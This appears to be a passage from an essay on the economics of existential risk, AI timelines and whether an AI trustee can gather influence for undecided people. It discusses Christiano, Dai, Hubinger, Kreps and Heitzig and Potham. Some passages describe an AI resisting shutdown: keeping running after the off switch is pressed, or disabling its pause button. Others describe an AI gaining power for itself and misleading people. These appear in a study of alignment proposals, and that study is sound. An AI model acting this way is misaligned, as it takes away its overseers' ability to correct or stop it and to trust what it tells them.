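The weight people put on survival can change as they get richer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in income makes survival worth more than ten times as many years of consumption, because extra goods add less and less to life. This value, measured in years, doesn't rise for someone who values each extra unit of consumption equally. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, which uses a risk aversion of 1.5, society moves workers into safety first and scientists only later. The yearly risk rises for a time and then falls, and he calls the dangerous period a "time of perils".

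Both formulas weigh survival against present consumption, so they don't fit a paperclip maximiser that consumes nothing until the end. Such an agent values a 1% better chance of survival as much as 1% more resources.

In Christiano's contest, the humans might have to pay for nearly all the safety research, though the AI would also benefit if the danger threatened everyone. Suppose both sides earn 5% a year and reinvest it, except that humans spend 16% of their earnings on safety for ten years. The AI's share would rise from 1% to only about 1.08%, a one-time loss that the majority can absorb.

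According to a forum *Summary*, Thorstad objected that an early version of Aschenbrenner's model assumes that consumption drives the risk, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, getting richer gives less reason to expect the risk to fall. A comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can drive people to develop dangerous technologies however rich they are. A trust in an arms race might therefore neglect protection even if its principals valued survival highly.

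### When research speeds up

If AI does most of the research, the whole sequence may take much less time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later paper with a different model, distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from having a dangerous technology and continues as long as the danger lasts, while transition risk comes from developing new technologies.

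Faster progress reduces state risk. If civilisation has to spend 50 years in a stage that carries a 1% risk each year, it has a 61% chance of surviving. If progress is ten times faster, the stage lasts five years and the chance rises to 95%. Faster progress also makes the order of research matter less. In the earlier example, if progress were ten times faster, developing the growth technology before the protection would mean one year of exposure instead of ten, and a 2% chance of ruin instead of 18%. Waiting for the protection would sacrifice only 2% of the final resources.

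Faster research may not reduce transition risk. If each of 50 discoveries has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 61%, however quickly they come. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, going faster increases the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for state risk requires every relevant technology to speed up equally. They give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but protective policies and tools do not. The yearly risk after t years is

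(1 + t)^k/(1 + t)²,

where the top represents technology and the bottom represents protection. The chance of surviving forever is 37% if k is 0 and 14% if k is 1/2. It falls to zero once k reaches 1. Something similar could happen if AI sped up laboratory work a hundredfold while factories still needed a year to make enough vaccine. The order would then matter more than before, because each year of unprotected exposure would include many more dangerous discoveries.

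The case for speed is stronger when policy responds well, because richer people are willing to sacrifice more for safety. The gain can still be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. A newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the risk-minimising rate of technology growth is typically positive and may be high. But a forum commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* notes that people worried about catastrophe mostly try to raise the share of resources spent on safety at a given rate of growth, which is a different choice from how fast to grow.

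Building research tools is a useful first project for nearly every goal, and an AI that can do research is the most powerful such tool. It may also be the technology that most needs safeguards in place before it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying advanced AI by a year could reduce the total risk even if nobody could delay other dangerous technologies. The delay should not last for centuries, because safety research probably has diminishing returns and another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive first.

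For example, suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, each later year lowers it by 10% less than the year before, and other technologies add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting is then worthwhile for 16 years for people who count all future generations and regard a few years' delay as unimportant.

People who care only about those now alive should choose a shorter delay if AI would also save lives. Jones mentions his earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 0.8%, another 0.4% of the people alive would die for each year of delay, and the best delay would fall from 16 years to five.

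## Can an AI accumulate well for people who do not yet know what they want?

People who care about all future generations would delay advanced AI longer than people who care only about those now alive, and many people have not decided which view they hold. An AI that serves these undecided people still has to make plans. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post about the strategy-stealing assumption, doubted that such an AI could plan as well as a rival with a definite goal.

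### Planning without a final goal

Christiano expects the aligned AI to use whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, rather than watch the rival and copy what it does. Dai objected that this procedure starts from a final goal, such as paperclips, and searches for the best way to achieve it. An aligned AI with undecided users has no such goal, so it can't literally run the same procedure.

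Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption covers this gap, since it supposes that good long-term plans have counterparts that gain flexible influence. The AI looks directly for a plan that is good for its user, without first working out how to make paperclips and then translating the result. Even if it knew nothing about the user, its plan should be at least as good as one that helps with many different long-term goals. He also thinks the AI would do much better to get into a good position and ask the user later than to estimate the user's values and optimise for the estimate.

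Dai then asked what would happen if the user did not realize a resource was valuable. Strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop are easy to overlook. Christiano relies on the AI to know what such things are worth, because it would have learned from an even smarter AI. He added that if users expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful than their own, by their own judgment their AI should gather what the rivals are gathering.

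Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might know that his opponent was getting the better position, but not what to play in response. He could only let a program of his own, which played to win, choose every move. Christiano had already said he had little time to continue, so he didn't reply. The chess example is a good objection to an AI that needs its user to understand each step. It also shows a limit of planning for flexibility. A program that only collected pieces and good squares would often get a promising position, but it could lose to one that sacrificed its queen to force checkmate.

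### Short-term preferences-on-reflection

Christiano calls the preferences such an AI should serve "short-term preferences-on-reflection". For example, a user may want to stay in control of her fund but not understand the AI's actions well enough to tell whether she is. The AI should go by what she would say if she understood. It should judge its next steps by whether she would want them, without first deciding what she would want for the distant future.

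Abram Demski and other readers found Christiano's use of the term short-term preferences confusing. Issa Rice listed six ways in which a preference might be short-term or long-term, and Christiano said he meant only two of them: the preference is about the near future, and the AI evaluates actions instead of pursuing a long-range goal. He added that people rank near-term events partly by their later consequences, so the short-term preferences he usually has in mind are for control, knowledge and resources rather than for immediate pleasures such as candy.

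Dai and Christiano did not settle what the AI should do when what its user wants now conflicts with what it expects she would want on reflection. Suppose she presses the off switch, but the AI believes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Dai pointed out that an AI that kept running would not be "corrigible" in the original sense, which requires an AI to cooperate when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Christiano replied that an AI that understands people well enough should be right on average when it refuses, though for safety it may be better to make it obey in every case.

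Rice thought that such an AI would often displease its user, since the point of reflection is to change one's mind. Dai added that the AI would have to learn how the user would reflect as well as what she wants now, and that it could be wrong about how she would reflect even if it was right about what she wants now. The danger is greatest for undecided people. If an AI is wrong about what they will eventually conclude, and they can't overrule it, it has in effect chosen their final goal for them.

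### Does the AI serve every goal equally well?

An AI that always tries to do what its users want may still be much better at achieving some goals than others. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, proposed a way to measure this. Let f be a planning method that takes an objective y and returns a policy, and let V_y be the value of a policy for that objective. Then

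neutrality(f) = standard deviation, over all objectives y, of [V_y(f(y)) − V_y(doing nothing)].

A lower figure means a more neutral method. If a method improves on doing nothing by 30 units for each of three objectives, the figure is 0. If the gains are 60, 20 and 10, the average is still 30, but the figure is about 22.

Such a measure might help with Dai's chess problem. Hubinger notes that an AI may need strategies that are hard to justify to a human overseer. If the AI could prove that a strategy favoured no objective over the others, the overseer could approve it without following every step.

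In the discussion, Hubinger acknowledged switching between two notions of strategy-stealing. The first concerns whether an AI can match the strategies of the other agents in the world. The second concerns whether a single AI design, copied many times and used to pursue different values, would give some of those values an advantage over others. He expects the two to coincide in practice because copying an existing AI is easier than designing a new one, so most early advanced AIs will probably be similar.

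A commenter objected that Hubinger's formula would make even an impartial planner look biased. Good planning can produce more paperclips but no perpetual motion machines, so the gains for these two objectives will always differ widely.

In 2020 Hubinger changed the measure to score success as a percentile. For an objective U, rank all possible actions from best to worst. Then find the smallest top fraction, q, for which choosing at random from that fraction does at least as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power is

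opt_U = −log₂ q.

An AI that does as well as a random choice from the top 1/1,024 of actions scores 10 bits, and one that only matches the top eighth scores 3. A training process is compatible with strategy-stealing if this score, opt_U, varies little across the objectives that people might give it. An AI that scores 10 bits at making paperclips and 10 bits at curing diseases would pass, even though making paperclips is far easier than curing diseases.

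This solves the problem for goals that are difficult but possible. If a goal is impossible, all actions are equally useless, so there is no smallest fraction and the score is undefined. Hubinger therefore excludes any objective for which a stricter selection of actions doesn't always give a better result.

He worries most about goals that are easy to measure. Suppose the head of Google has an AI that obeys him but is much better at making money than at improving the world. Competition may force him to give it more and more power, and his other values would gradually lose influence. One commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the rest. They could, but a company that did this might fall behind its competitors.

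Passing Hubinger's test would not be enough for undecided people. The test measures how well an AI pursues a goal that someone has already given it, and an AI could score 10 bits on each of two goals by following incompatible plans. Undecided people would have to give it the goal of gathering influence they can use later. Success at that goal is only partly easy to measure, because anyone can count the money in an account, but it is harder to check that its owners still control it.

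### Choosing the menu before the meal

Economists have studied people who know that their tastes may change. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who first chooses a menu of options and later picks one item from it. The person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.

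A diner who is sure to want steak gains nothing if the menu also offers fish. Suppose instead that she is equally likely to want either, and that a dish is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. A menu with only steak is worth 7 on average, and so is a menu with only fish, but a menu with both is worth 10. Kreps proves a result in the other direction. If someone's choices among menus meet certain conditions, they fit a formula of the form

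value of menu A = Σ p(s) · (value of the best item in A for taste s),

where p(s) is the probability of ending up with taste s. The person chooses as if uncertain about future tastes, even if she has never thought about them.

A trustee might use this theorem to infer its principals' possible goals from the options they want to keep open, though their choices leave some uncertainty. For example, a diner who will probably want steak, but would care a great deal about fish if she wanted it, may choose the same menus as one who is equally likely to want either. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends Kreps's result to a richer range of options, which makes the set of future preferences that explains people's choices essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. A trustee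 that kept every option open would serve such people badly.

*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) extends the theory to people who repeatedly decide how much to spend and save while their tastes keep changing. Their situation is closer to that of a trust that makes payments every year.

We can't tell how cautious a person is from her preference for longer menus. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that the same choices also fit someone who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes and judges each menu by the worst case. A trustee would still have to find out whether its principals want the best average result or the best worst case.

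### The cost of not knowing the goal

Suppose a trustee's principals will turn out to have one of three final goals, each equally likely. A general plan is worth 90 whichever goal they have. A plan tailored to one goal is worth 100 if they have that goal and 40 otherwise, which averages 60. The trustee should choose the general plan and switch to a tailored one only if it becomes more than five-sixths certain of the goal. But a rival that has known its own goal from the start gets 100, so the trustee is 10% behind.

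If the general plan were worth only 55, a trustee that wanted the best average would choose a tailored plan, but a trustee that judged by the worst case would stay with the general one.

A single 10% loss is minor, for example when the trust converts its general equipment at the end, but a 10% loss every time the trust reinvests acts like a lower growth rate. After ten rounds, the trust has 0.9^10, or 35%, of what it would have had if it had known the goal. After 44 rounds, humans who began with 99% of all resources would have less than an AI that began with 1%.

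The trustee can limit the damage by dividing its money at the start, as it could when it did not know its principals' attitude to risk. Here it creates three equal funds, each tailored to one goal. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that a fund tailored to the wrong goal keeps only 40% of its relative value each round.

| Rounds of reinvestment | General plan | Three tailored funds |
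|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 35% | 33% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
| 44 | 1% | 33% |

From the eleventh round on, the three funds do better whichever goal the principals choose. Humans who started with 99% would keep about 97% of the useful resources. This works only if the list of goals is short and includes the right one. With a thousand goals, each fund would start with a thousandth of the money, and the humans would end up with about 9%.

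The loss also depends on how long people take to decide. Dai quotes Christiano describing his approach as an interim solution that would end before people had access to most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years. If the general plan lost 0.1% a year for a thousand years, people would end up with 37% of the resources they could have had. To keep the total loss to about a tenth, the yearly loss has to be no more than 0.01%.

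Dai suggested another problem with waiting. People and their AIs may need to make some important decisions, such as what to commit to in a negotiation, before they have done much more thinking. Principals who put these decisions off while their AI races for resources may decide too late. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Christiano's post, replied that the only thinking that should matter here is thinking about the negotiation itself. Designing better cooling for computers wouldn't spoil such a decision, but studying how other civilisations bargain might.

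### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose to give an AI an objective that doesn't require it to learn what anyone wants. The AI would try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. In their preferred version, a person's power in a given situation is

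log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she tried. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The unit is the bit, so a person who can be certain of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which together give four goals a probability of 1/2 each, counts as 0 bits.

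If the values in the example with three goals are chances of success, the general plan gives 1.28 bits and a tailored plan 0.40, so the AI would choose the general plan. But if the general plan gave each goal a 65% chance, the AI would choose a tailored plan, even though the tailored plan's average chance is 60%. The measure can therefore rank a high chance of achieving one goal above a moderate chance of achieving any of the three, while a cautious trustee for undecided people would want the opposite.

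The measure works against inequality between people. Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−power) for everyone and have the AI keep this total low. Two people with 1 bit each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them lost her last choice between two options, her term would rise to 1, and no gain in the other person's power could bring the total back down to 1. The AI also counts people's power in later periods, with some discounting. It maximises only "softly", usually picking actions with high scores but not always the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important about power.

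Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in several simple cases:

- It would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with long menus. In one model the best number is e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. At β = 3, this is about 19 options.
- It would make binding promises, such as labelling its buttons and doing what the labels say, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond.
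- It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then lose its help for good. If its help were valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too.
- It might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate.

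Dai's worry about the off switch also applies to the third case. An AI that manages a large fund for people adds to their measured power, which gives it a reason to keep itself running.

Heitzig and Potham also ran a small simulation in which a person in a grid wanted to reach a particular square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can be useful without knowing the goal, at least when one obstacle blocks many goals. The grid contained no competitor, so the simulation doesn't show whether such an AI could keep up with a rival that had a definite goal.

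*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later paper by the same pair, derives most of a revised measure from explicit axioms and gives less weight to goals that people reach later. It also gives an exact result for an AI that asks people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, the AI should ask for confirmation once. The person's discounted chance of getting what she wants is then about 96%, compared with 89% if the AI obeys immediately. Asking twice also gives about 96%, but slightly less than asking once.

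Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen set of possible goals, or the wrong level of detail in the AI's model of the world, could lead to "wishful thinking". For instance, if the model treated ten brands of identical steel wire as ten goals, anyone who could buy all ten would seem to have 3.3 bits of power. Tarsney's proof that no complete scale of power predicts every agent's choices is another reason to examine the list of goals behind any such measure.

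They also suggest a middle course, in which the AI could begin with no idea what people want and then give more weight to some goals as it learns. This may suit people who have partly decided. If the AI became 90% sure of one of the three goals in the earlier example, the plan tailored to that goal would score highest on the weighted measure.

### When undecided people have to work together

Undecided people also have to cooperate with one another, and Christiano thinks that actors with explicit values may find this easier. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, they can agree on a formula that weights each product, then pool their resources to pursue it. People who can't yet state their values can't write such a formula, so they need some way to govern whatever they produce together. AIs with 1% of all resources might therefore form one very efficient coalition, while humans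 with the other 99% fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

Some ways of gaining influence are also hard to copy. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. Members with other values can't use the same manoeuvres, though they may be able to set up a different parliament. People can gain influence by helping others who share their values, but how well this works depends on how common those values are.

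Christiano didn't expect coordination to be a big problem, partly because the AIs' advantage can't exceed what a coalition gains from its size. If the AIs' coalition made them 20% richer once, their share would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. Dai was less confident, especially about coordination across cosmic distances, and cited Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard.

One of Christiano's remedies is a lottery that puts many people's resources under a single owner. Suppose 100 people each have one unit of money, which would double if they invested separately but triple if one person controlled it all. With a lottery, each person has a 1% chance of getting 300 units, for an average of 3 units instead of 2. This is a good deal for someone whose goal always benefits from more resources, but a bad one for someone who only wants a comfortable life.

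The participants can improve the deal by bargaining before the draw. They might agree that the winner will give each loser one unit and keep 201, so the average is still 3 units per person. Christiano suggests that people could gather resources now and hold the lottery later, so they have time to become wiser and make such bargains before anyone knows who will win.

People who dislike lotteries could fairly divide what a coalition produces and then negotiate over how to use it. They could also let members vote to block certain uses, or hand some decisions to parties they all trust. Christiano expects many of these arrangements to work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences, or who at least trust one another not to demand concessions by threatening to do something terrible with their share.
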